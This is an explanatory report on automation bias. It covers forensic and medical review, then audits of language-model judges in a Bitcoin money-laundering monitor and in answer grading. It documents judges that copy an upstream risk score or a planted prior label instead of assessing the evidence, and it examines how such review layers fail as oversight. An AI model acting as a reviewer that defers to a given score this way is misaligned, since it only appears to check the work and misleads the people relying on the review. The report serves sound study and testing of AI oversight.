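The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) found that the laboratory had made significant progress. Examiners now had to finish and record their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print. This decide-first rule applies within one examiner's work and is meant to prevent circular reasoning. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, add that examiners must separately record any feature they later rely on that differs from their first analysis. The slides also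 describe a blind-verification policy for cases that rest on a single conclusion, under which the verifier doesn't learn the first examiner's conclusion or identity, or anything about the case.

Limiting blind checks to conclusions based on a single print reduces the work and covers the cases most exposed to error, because a chance resemblance is much less likely to recur on a second print from the same person. The fuller records also added work, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General warned that the laboratory would need many more staff or fewer cases.

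The FBI also rechecked 16 earlier identifications that had, like Mayfield's, come from a computer search on a digital image. The new examiners did not know the original conclusions and confirmed all 16. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if 5% of such identifications were wrong, a sample of 16 would contain no errors 44% of the time.

### Review bias in diagnostic research

A reviewer who knows the upstream system's verdict can also distort measurements of that system's accuracy. To evaluate a new diagnostic test, researchers compare its results with a *reference standard*, such as a specialist's reading of a scan, which they treat as the truth. If the specialist already knows the new test's result, it may influence how they read unclear scans. The test then appears more accurate than it is, because its own result affected the standard used to judge it. Medical researchers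 call this *review bias*.

Suppose a test is right for 80% of people with a disease and 80% of people without it, in a study with equal numbers of both. Suppose also that one scan in ten is unclear, and that the specialist settles each of these by going along with the test. On the clear scans, the test scores 80%. On the unclear ones, it scores 100%, because it has supplied the answer. Its measured accuracy is then:

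*0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%*

Lijmer and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated this bias from 218 evaluations of medical tests. They used the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 1.3 times as high in studies whose reference readers knew the test result, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.9. In the example above, the true ratio is 16 and the measured one is about 20.8, which is also 1.3 times as high. So the average bias they found is about what would result if readers copied the test on one unclear case in ten.

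The estimate is uncertain, because a later analysis of 487 studies by Rutjes and colleagues (2006) found no clear effect of blinding. An average across medicine is also a poor guide to a particular reader. The bias should be small where the reference standard is unambiguous, such as a death or a laboratory culture, and larger where it depends on judgment. The copying reviewer in the 100,000-item example, whose confirmations gave the detector its false precision, is an extreme case.

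### Wrong advice from language models

The mammography systems mark regions or suggest a category, while a language model's output can also include an argument for its answer. Fluent, confident prose might make people defer more, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly. In trials, however, doctors have followed wrong advice from language models.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For one group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. As in the study by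 Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without advice, so the gap combines the harm of bad recommendations with any benefit of good ones. Still, it shows that the doctors were vulnerable to bad recommendations even after 20 hours of training.

A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, measured how trainee radiologists classified breast images separately from the management they recommended. Wrong risk estimates from a language model did not significantly reduce the trainees' accuracy on the BI-RADS category. But in 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in 4.3% of evaluations. An audit of the categories alone would have found little wrong, even though the estimates had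 changed the recommended care. The same could happen in any pipeline where a reviewer both labels an item and chooses an action.

### Deciding first and being accountable

The most direct remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this along with other designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's answer. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

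Committing to an answer first can also make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Requiring reviewers to decide first can therefore reduce helpful corrections as well as harmful changes.

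Results on accountability are mixed. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found no significant effect of imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

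### What carries over to models

Some of these findings are warnings for anyone using a language model as a reviewer. People defer more when their own evidence is weak, and they can reinterpret that evidence to suit a verdict. Average accuracy can improve even as reviewers do much worse on the cases the upstream system got wrong. Telling reviewers to verify is not enough to make them do it. The human results suggest hypotheses that can each be tested in a model, but they are not evidence that models behave the same way.

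In any case, the causes differ between people and language models. Parasuraman and Manzey's account depends on a person dividing limited attention among competing tasks over a long session. A language model doesn't tire, and if each item gets a separate call, a heavy caseload doesn't distract it from the item in its prompt. It also doesn't risk its career by contradicting a supervisor. If it still follows a score, the cause must be something else, such as its training or how the prompt presents the score. Remedies that rely on rest, staffing or professional pride have no obvious equivalent for models.

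Models are much easier to test than human reviewers. Dror waited years so that examiners would forget their old cases, and Taib and colleagues waited six weeks between rounds. An engineer can run a label-flip test in two fresh sessions with no shared memory, and repeat it many times to average out noise. Dror and Charlton had only 48 judgments. Blind review is also easier to enforce with models, because software can withhold the score until the model has returned its answer, as long as nothing else in the input reveals it.

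### Automation bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Providers must supply these systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse the output and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too heavily. The article concerns oversight by natural persons, so adding an LLM judge to a pipeline does not satisfy it.

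Article 14's demand for awareness of automation bias is modest given the evidence. Skitka's training about the bias reduced only one of the two types of error, and the doctors in Pakistan showed the bias even though they had studied AI. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits, where it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first's conclusion, which is the point on which the panel criticised the FBI.

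Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, without changing what Article 14 requires.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose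 protection, because the agency would escape the rule and the bank could not explain a score whose workings it didn't know. Adding a human or a second model at the end of a pipeline therefore doesn't by itself exempt the upstream score from Article 22.

The court set no threshold for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That is an agreement rate, so it can't show how many of those applicants the bank would have refused without the score. A label-flip test on the bank's staff could measure that. The Commission's proposals of November 2025 would amend Article 22 to make it easier to justify automated decisions that are needed for a contract, but would leave open how much a recipient must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision.

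## A money-laundering monitor whose language-model judge follows the risk score

The question in the SCHUFA case was how heavily a bank relied on someone else's score. Chaughule and colleagues measured that kind of reliance in a money-laundering monitor where both the scorer and the reviewer are models. They could test the score's influence by rerunning the same case with a different score, instead of inferring it from how often the scorer and reviewer agreed.

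Compliance departments want such systems because they get far more alerts than their staff can read. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype, built with a Danish start-up, whose rules raised about 3 million alerts on 816,227 trades in digital collectibles. A language model can also write up each case. *Regulatory Graphs and GenAI for Real-Time Transaction Monitoring and Compliance Explanation* (Khanvilkar and Kommuru, 2025) describes a system in which a graph neural network flags transactions and GPT-4 explains each flag by citing regulatory clauses. GPT-4 played no part in the decision, whereas the language model in the monitor that Chaughule and colleagues audited gives its own verdict.

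### The parts of the pipeline

The audit uses Elliptic++, a dataset that Elmougy and Liu (2023) published with *Demystifying Fraudulent Transactions and Illicit Nodes in the Bitcoin Network*. It covers 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 822,942 wallet addresses. The label is "illicit" for 4,545 transactions, "licit" for 42,019, and unknown for the rest. Most of the transaction features have no published meaning because the company that supplied them wanted to protect its intellectual property. A typical row includes the entry "LF_1 = −0.155493".

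A transaction goes through these steps:

1. A detector gives the transaction a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. A separate wallet model scores the wallets linked to the transaction.
3. An investigator agent gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbours with a limited number of tool calls. It can see the scores.
4. A compliance agent retrieves clauses from six regulatory documents. Software removes any citation that does not match the retrieved text.
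5. An LLM judge, normally Llama 3.1 8B, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and gives a verdict.
6. A gate, which is also a language model, cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses do not support it.
7. A fixed rule flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge and the gate concluded.

The pipeline can then file a suspicious activity report, the formal notice that firms send to the authorities, but only if the transaction's score is at least 0.70. The score can therefore affect a report through both the judge's prompt and this threshold.

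### Changing only the score

Chaughule and colleagues first tested the judge alone, without the gate or the wallet rule. They assembled 76 bundles of evidence. For 24, they invented a policy so that the right answer was known. Another 28 were written cases covering 14 laundering patterns, in matched versions that differed only in the facts that determined whether the conduct was a violation. The last 24 were real Elliptic++ transactions with their anonymous features.

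The judge received each bundle five times with a score of 0.10 and five times with a score of 0.90. Four models served as the judge: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. Each model was run with the pipeline's own prompt, which tells the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, and with a neutral prompt that describes the score as an uncertain estimate.

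The *score effect* is the share of cases flagged at 0.90 minus the share flagged at 0.10. At 100%, the score alone decides. The results for the written cases and the real transactions were:

| Judge | Written cases, pipeline prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin transactions, pipeline prompt | Bitcoin transactions, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | 96% | 48% | 100% | 57% |
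| **Llama 70B** | 15% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen 7B** | 86% | 9% | 100% | 13% |
| **Qwen 14B** | 42% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

With the pipeline prompt, all four models followed the score on every real transaction. This result fairly describes the pipeline as built, but it is weaker evidence of the models' own tendencies, because the prompt included an instruction to match the score's tier. The neutral prompt is a better test of those tendencies, and with it Llama 70B still followed the score every time.

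Qwen 14B's score effect was 0% because it never flagged any of these transactions under the neutral prompt. That result doesn't show that it judged them independently of the risk score, so a score effect means little without the flag rates.

The models did better when they could read the evidence. Under the same pipeline prompt, Llama 70B's score effect fell from 100% on the Bitcoin transactions to 15% on the written cases. When the facts were plain, the model mostly ignored the instruction to match the tier. On the invented policy, the score had no effect on Llama 70B or Qwen 14B under this prompt, but it determined every verdict from Llama 8B.

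The right answer to each written case is known, which also allows a harder test where the score contradicts it. In these *forced conflicts*, a violating case came with a score of 0.10 (a false assurance) or a compliant one with a score of 0.90 (a false alarm). Llama 8B followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, Qwen 14B in 42% and Llama 70B in 16%. These figures almost equal the models' score effects, which implies that the models made hardly any mistakes when the score was correct.

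Chaughule and colleagues wrote these cases themselves, and no compliance officer reviewed them. Several of the violating cases closely paraphrase the clause they break. Llama 8B therefore failed an easy test, and Llama 70B's 16% may be too optimistic for real cases, where the facts are rarely so clear.

In another experiment, they showed Llama 8B and Qwen 14B five different scores on a set of 120 Elliptic++ cases, and also hid the score. The judges flagged this share of samples:

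| Score shown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | 0% | 0% | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen 14B** | 0% | 0% | 16% | 45% | 62% | 58% |

The share of cases Llama flags is close to a step function of the risk score. This would be reasonable for someone who knew only the score, since they would pick a cut-off and flag everything above it. If the evidence also mattered, the cut-off would vary from case to case and the share flagged would rise gradually. The evidence therefore seems to have had almost no effect on Llama's decisions. Qwen's share rises more gradually, which could be due to the evidence or to noise.

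The last column shows how much the choice of comparison matters in a label-flip test. Llama gave the same verdicts with the score hidden as with a score of 0.9, but changed every verdict when the score was 0.1.

### Tracing a flag to its source

A judge can copy the score and still have no influence on what the pipeline does. Chaughule and colleagues developed *decision-source attribution*, a set of three calculations, to find out which component determines the pipeline's decision. Two of the calculations involve switching components off, which the team defined in advance. When switched off, a judge abstains, a gate lets every flag through, and a rule never fires.

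The simplest calculation tests for a *but-for cause* by switching off one component, leaving the others as they were and checking whether the outcome changes. This can miss obvious causes. Suppose the judge and the wallet rule both flag a transaction, and either flag is enough to produce the outcome. Switching off only one of them doesn't change the outcome, so neither is a but-for cause.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how many other things would have to change before a component became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, then:

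*degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)*

In the example, the judge becomes decisive once the rule is off, so *k* is 1 and the judge's responsibility is 1/2. The rule's responsibility is also 1/2, for the same reason. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates the formula with elections. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1.

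Because a language model's verdicts vary between runs, the next calculation uses the probability of a flag over repeated runs. Write *v(S)* for that probability when only the components in the set *S* are on. Now switch the components on one at a time and record how much each one changes the probability. A component's *Shapley credit* is its average change over all possible orders:

*credit of component i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]*

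where *S* is the set of components already on when *i* joins.

Suppose the judge flags a transaction in 40% of runs and the wallet rule always flags it. If the judge joins first, it raises the probability of a flag from 0 to 0.4. If it joins after the rule, it adds nothing. Its credit is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0 = 0.2. The rule adds 1 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its credit is 0.8. The credits add up to 1, the difference in flag probability between having both on and both off.

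Credit can also be negative. Suppose the judge always flags a transaction, the gate always cancels the flag, and there is no wallet rule. The judge then has a credit of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, even though none of its flags survives, and the gate has a credit of ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −½.

Responsibility and credit can differ. Chaughule and colleagues tried a version of the wallet rule that could also clear a flag if every linked wallet scored below 0.50. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already cancelled every flag, so the rule had nothing to clear and its responsibility was 0. Its credit was still −1/6, because in one of the six orders in which the three components can be added, the rule comes after the judge but before the gate and clears the flag. An auditor who wants to know what happened in a particular case needs the responsibility figure, while an engineer deciding which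 components to keep would learn more from the credit.

The last calculation follows the score along its separate routes, using definitions from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013). Let *Y(a, b)* be the probability of an outcome when the rules read score *a* and the judge reads score *b*. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9:

*direct effect = Y(0.9, 0.1) − Y(0.1, 0.1)*

*indirect effect = Y(0.1, 0.9) − Y(0.1, 0.1)*

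*total effect = Y(0.9, 0.9) − Y(0.1, 0.1)*

The risk score has a direct effect on the outcome and an indirect effect through the judge. In production, both paths always use the same score, so *Y(0.9, 0.1)*, where the scores differ, never occurs. In an experiment, software can give each path a different score.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the judge copies the score, a rule flags everything scoring at least 0.70, and the monitor raises a flag if either the rule or the judge does. Raising only the rule's score produces a flag, and so does raising only the judge's. The direct and indirect effects are each 1, but the total effect is also 1 because the monitor can raise at most one flag.

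### The wallet rule earns most of the credit

Chaughule and colleagues applied this method to 120 cases, with Llama 8B as the judge. Eighty were licit controls, half with high scores and half with low ones. The other 40 were "hard cases" linked to a wallet labelled illicit, but only eight of these were illicit transactions. The counts differ because Elmougy and Liu labelled a wallet in the dataset illicit if it took part in at least one illicit transaction, even if its others were licit.

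The pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587. The credit for those flags divided as follows:

| | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 120 cases** | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| **80 licit controls** | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| **40 hard cases** | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The wallet rule accounted for 0.554 of the 0.587, or about 94%. The judge's 0.119 came entirely from false alarms on licit controls, and the gate cancelled most of them. In two published systems, OCR-APT and RiskTagger, the audit also traced the decision to a component other than the language model.

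A component can receive high credit without being accurate. The wallet rule flagged about 31 of the 40 hard cases, but only four of those were illicit transactions. The full pipeline flagged about 70 of the 120 cases, and roughly 6% of those flags were correct. Picking cases at random would have done about as well, since 7% of them were illicit. The mix of cases was deliberately difficult and included only eight illicit transactions, so these percentages don't estimate how the pipeline would perform in use.

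The wallet model behind the rule is also weak. It has an F1 of only 0.28 out of 1, a measure that combines precision and the share of illicit wallets found. *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, 2026) suggests why such models can look much better in published tests. A random forest, an ordinary statistical classifier, scored 0.846 on Elliptic++ wallets when training and test wallets came from the same periods. It scored 0.291 when the test included only wallets that first appeared after the training period and the training features contained no later information.

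The direct and indirect effects show that the judge's deference barely changed the final flags. Llama's flag rate rose from 0% to 100% as the score rose, but the pipeline's flag rate moved by only 3.7 percentage points. With Qwen 14B as the judge, the pipeline's rate did not move. The gate rejected nearly all the judge's flags, and the wallet rule decided the rest. A pipeline without that gate would have passed on the copied verdicts.

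For suspicious activity reports, the direct effect was 0.32 with Llama and 0.55 with Qwen. The indirect effect was zero by design, because the 0.70 threshold blocks every report at a transaction score of 0.1, whatever the judge reads.

### A prompt that did not fit

In the first runs, the judge never flagged a hard case and seemed to have no effect. This happened because Chaughule and colleagues had not set the limit on how many *tokens*, or word fragments, the language model could take in at once. The server applied its own limit and cut off longer prompts without warning.

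They ran the models with Ollama, a program for running language models on a local computer. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default context length depends on the graphics processor's memory: about 4,000 tokens with less than 24 GiB, 32,000 with up to 48 GiB, and 256,000 with more. The same pipeline can therefore process its whole prompt on one computer but lose part of it on another.

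The judge returned no verdict in 70% of the 120 cases with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but returned one in every case when the limit was 32,000. In a separate test on 24 transactions, Chaughule and colleagues set the limit to 2,048 tokens, which cut off part of the judge's instructions. Llama 8B and Qwen 14B each gave no valid verdict in 720 calls, whatever the risk score.

If a judge returned nothing, a label-flip test that counted missing verdicts as "not flagged" would record no flips, and the broken judge could appear independent of the score. The error also affects attribution. With the shorter limit, the judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero and the gate's rose from −0.087 to +0.095, so the gate appeared to add flags instead of cancelling them.

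### Why hiding the score was not enough

Chaughule and colleagues next removed every score from the judge's prompt and ran the 120 cases again. The table gives the share of samples that the judge flagged and the share that the pipeline sent to a person:

| Judge | Flagged: high-scoring licit | Flagged: low-scoring licit | Flagged: illicit | Sent to a person: licit | Sent to a person: illicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
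| **Llama 8B, score shown** | 86% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| **Llama 8B, score hidden** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen 14B, score shown** | 57% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| **Qwen 14B, score hidden** | 72% | 37% | 75% | 73% | 100% |

Without the score, Llama flagged everything. Its verdicts no longer depended on the score, but they did not depend on the evidence either.

Qwen distinguished between cases, so its results look more like judgment. It still flagged high-scoring licit transactions about twice as often as low-scoring licit ones, even though the prompt no longer contained the score. When Chaughule and colleagues changed the score upstream, all 600 of the judge's replies stayed identical to the last character.

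The evidence was the remaining source of information about the scores, because the investigator had seen them when it gathered the evidence. To measure how much the evidence still revealed, Chaughule and colleagues described each investigation by 14 structural features, such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors. They then tried to predict from these features alone whether a transaction belonged to the high-scoring or low-scoring group.

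The measure of success was AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a random high-scoring transaction above a random low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the shape of the evidence had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.49 when the group labels were shuffled. So someone who read none of the findings could often tell which group a case came from.

How the information got in remains partly uncertain. The investigator might leave a similar trail without seeing the score, because the detector bases its score on the transaction, and a risky-looking transaction may have more linked wallets to look up. Shuffling the labels rules out a chance pattern but not this explanation. Repeating the investigations with false scores would distinguish the effect of the score from that of the transaction.

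The score may also have influenced the judge through the retrieved clauses, because the pipeline adjusted its search queries to the score. On the written cases, these queries found only 14% of the clauses specific to the case, while queries based on the facts found 52%. The score-adjusted queries also returned the same clauses for a violating case and its compliant counterpart. One of the investigator's tools also returned fields derived from the correct labels in 17 of 154 investigations. To blind the judge fully, engineers would have to withhold the score from the investigator and the search queries as well, and keep the labels out of the tools.

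### Sending disagreements to people

The hidden-score runs were part of a redesign that Chaughule and colleagues call *blind-first*. The judge gives its verdict without the scores, and the wallet rule runs separately. If the judge and the rule disagree, or if the gate finds that the clauses don't support the judge's flag, the case goes to a person. In the original design, the wallet rule overrides the judge.

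Blind-first routing sent all eight illicit transactions to a person with either judge. With Llama, it also sent every licit control to a person, so it did not separate the two groups. With Qwen, it sent 73% of the licit controls to a person, which separated the groups slightly, but eight illicit cases are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

The blind-first pipeline could create a lot of extra work for human reviewers. Half of the licit controls had high scores by design, but most ordinary transactions are likely to have low ones. With Qwen as the judge, the pipeline sent 58% of the low-scoring licit controls to people, which would mean 580 reviews for every 1,000 such transactions. At the average of about two hours that Axelsen and colleagues cite for a suspicious-activity case, those reviews would take 1,160 hours. Staff might dismiss many of these cases faster, but even ten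 minutes each would take almost 100 hours.

### Illicit transactions that the detector missed

A judge is most useful where the detector is wrong, so Chaughule and colleagues collected 74 transactions that the detector had scored below 0.5, of which 26 were illicit and 48 licit. They excluded transactions with nearby wallets that had been active during the wallet model's training period, so that the model could not benefit from having seen those wallets.

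The pipeline flagged 12 of the 26 illicit transactions (46%) and 18 of the 48 licit ones (38%). The ratio of these rates, 1.23, is the likelihood ratio in the odds formula at the start. If 1% of transactions were illicit, a flag would raise the probability that a transaction was illicit to only about 1.2%. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.14, which includes 1, so the flags may carry no information.

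All these flags came from the wallet rule. The judge saw a low score each time and flagged none of the 74 transactions, which included all the illicit ones that the detector had missed. With the score hidden, it flagged all 74, and the gate cancelled 70 of those flags. The judge did not distinguish illicit from licit transactions in either condition.

The underlying data did contain signs of illicit activity. On a larger set of 81 illicit and 1,352 licit transactions, a simple statistical model that combined ten features of the transaction graph caught 38.3% of the illicit ones and wrongly flagged 12.0% of the licit ones. Its likelihood ratio was 3.19, compared with 1.80 for the wallet rule. Chaughule and colleagues call the model a proof of concept because they had only 56 illicit cases to train it on.

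### When following the detector is reasonable

The best defence of the judge is that it had no better evidence than the score. Showing a language model the score also does not necessarily make the result worse. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compared methods on synthetic money-laundering data by how well they ranked suspicious cases above innocent ones. The paper's system gives a language model the alert data, which can include a detector's score, along with retrieved evidence and extra checks. It achieved 0.75 out of 1, the highest of the methods compared, which included graph-based detectors and a language model working alone. The comparison did not isolate the effect of the detector's score.

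Uddin (2026), in *Who Sent It or How It Moved?*, tested whether classifiers trained on Elliptic++ just recognise senders they have seen before. On the same kind of ranking measure, a classifier given only the senders' history scored 0.340, while one given all the transaction features scored 0.986. When none of the sending addresses in the test had appeared in training, a classifier using the transactions' own features still scored 0.883. The anonymous features therefore contain information that a trained detector can use but a language model probably cannot.

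The detector may still deserve less trust than its test results suggest. Liang and colleagues describe earlier work showing that many of the transaction features in this dataset include information from after the transaction, which a detector in live use would not have.

The forced conflicts weaken the defence further. In those cases, Llama 8B followed the score 96% of the time even though it could read facts that contradicted the score. The pipeline prompt explains part of this, since it instructed the judge to match the score's tier, but with the neutral prompt, Llama 8B's score effect on the written cases fell only to 48%.

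A judge that can't read the evidence is no more useful than the copying reviewer in the 100,000-item example, even where following the score is reasonable. Its citations do little to support the verdict, because most of the judges still flagged violating cases when Chaughule and colleagues replaced the relevant clauses with ones that did not apply.

Giving the judge readable evidence would be more useful, and this is now possible for this dataset. Liang and colleagues linked the anonymous transactions to the public Bitcoin ledger and worked out exact definitions for 55 wallet features. Their recalculated values matched the published ones for at least 99.9% of the labelled wallets. An engineer could use the same link to show the judge the amounts, fees, dates and counterparties.

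Readable fields alone may not be enough to keep a small model from following the risk score. Chaughule and colleagues also ran their pipeline on simulated bank transfers with ordinary amounts and currencies. The judge flagged one of 20 laundering transfers that the detector had scored below 0.5. It flagged 13 of 40 licit transfers scored above 0.5 and none of 40 scored below 0.5.

The audit used models small enough to run locally, and today's strongest models can do much more with a ledger. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency cases and had it trace the money through Ethereum records. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case. In the three largest cases, it found fewer than 2% of the relevant transfers because it stopped before exploring most of the trail. Fu and colleagues did not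 give the model a risk score, so their results don't show whether it would keep to its own reading of the records if a detector contradicted it.

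## Judges shown an earlier score or label

Kapetanovic and colleagues had judges grade short, readable texts, and the earlier scores in the prompt were random numbers. This was nearly the opposite of the Bitcoin monitor, where the judges could barely read their evidence and the detector's score deserved some trust.

The team set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight other models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark. There were three versions of the prompt:

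- the task, the answer and the scoring guide
- the same material plus a notice that the answer was a revision
- the same material plus the notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" below 3.99

The prior scores were always below the pass mark because the experiment imitates a workflow in which only failed answers come back for another round. Each model graded each answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperature settings. That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. Adding the notice, attempt number and prior score to the bare prompt had these effects:

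| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Sonnet** | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| **GPT-4.1** | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, though only just for Gemma and Llama 70B. Claude's interval is wide, from −1.139 to −0.245, because the effect varied a lot among the 20 texts. The two increases in the share passed could be due to chance.

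A large drop in score doesn't always change many verdicts. DeepSeek's scores fell almost four times as far as Gemma's, but its pass rate fell less. The drop in pass rate depends on how many answers a judge would otherwise have scored just above 4.0.

Competent answers tend to score near the top of the scale, so the scores might have fallen because they had little room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of model and task whose average score without metadata was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

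### Does the size of the prior score matter?

The team tested whether lower prior scores reduce the grade more by giving GPT-4.1 one piece of creative writing with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Its average grade was 5.00 with the bare prompt, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. The model gave "5" a 93% probability of being the first digit of its grade with the bare prompt, but gave "4" almost 100% with any of the four prior scores. The presence of a prior score seemed to affect the grade far more than its size did.

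The first digit is a coarse measure, though, since grades of 4.1 and 4.6 both begin with a 4. The digits after the decimal point could have followed the prior score without changing these probabilities. The pattern also appeared only partly in Llama 3.2 3B and not at all in the two larger Llama models.

A test of GPT-4.1 on one summary points the other way. The average grade was 4.245 without metadata and 3.817 with it, and each extra point of prior score raised the grade by about 0.267. Suppose the judge simply mixed its own grade with the prior score, giving the prior score a weight *w*. The prior scores averaged 2.475, so:

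*(1 − w) × 4.245 + w × 2.475 = 3.817*

This gives a *w* of about 0.24. A judge that mixed the two in this way would raise its grade by 0.24 for each extra point of prior score, which is close to what the team measured. On this summary, GPT-4.1 behaved much as if it gave a random number a quarter of the weight. A straight line through the results gives a grade of about 3.4 when the prior score is 1.0 and 4.2 when it is 3.9, so the same summary would fail with the lower prior score and pass with the higher one.

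### Wrong labels on compliance cases

The compliance experiment used 441 real cases that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Llama-3-8B had mislabelled 222 of them. Showing GPT-4.1 those wrong labels roughly halved the share it corrected. The revision notice alone did not lower that share, which was 22.97% with the notice and 21.62% with the bare prompt.

For each of the 219 cases that Llama had labelled correctly, Kapetanovic and colleagues picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier result. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases it had labelled correctly without seeing a label, 17 changed to the wrong label it was shown, a harmful flip rate of at least 10.2%. Some of these changes may be noise, but noise would not be expected to favour the label shown, and overall agreement with that label rose from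 25 cases to 41.

### Reasoning step by step and warning the judge

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before deciding. The other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. On the single summary, the results for GPT-4.1 were:

| Prompt | Grade without metadata | Grade with metadata | Change | Effect of each extra point of prior score |
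|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| **Step by step** | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| **Warning** | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled the influence of each point of prior score and used 18% more tokens. The warning stopped the size of the prior score from mattering, but showing the metadata still lowered the grade by as much as before. Because the warning raised grades both with and without the metadata, an engineer who looked only at grades with it would see a rise from 3.8 to just above the pass mark and might wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

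The warning did better on the compliance cases:

| Prompt | Llama's errors corrected: label hidden → wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other cases: label hidden → wrong label shown | Correct verdicts that became the planted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| **Step by step** | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| **Warning** | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

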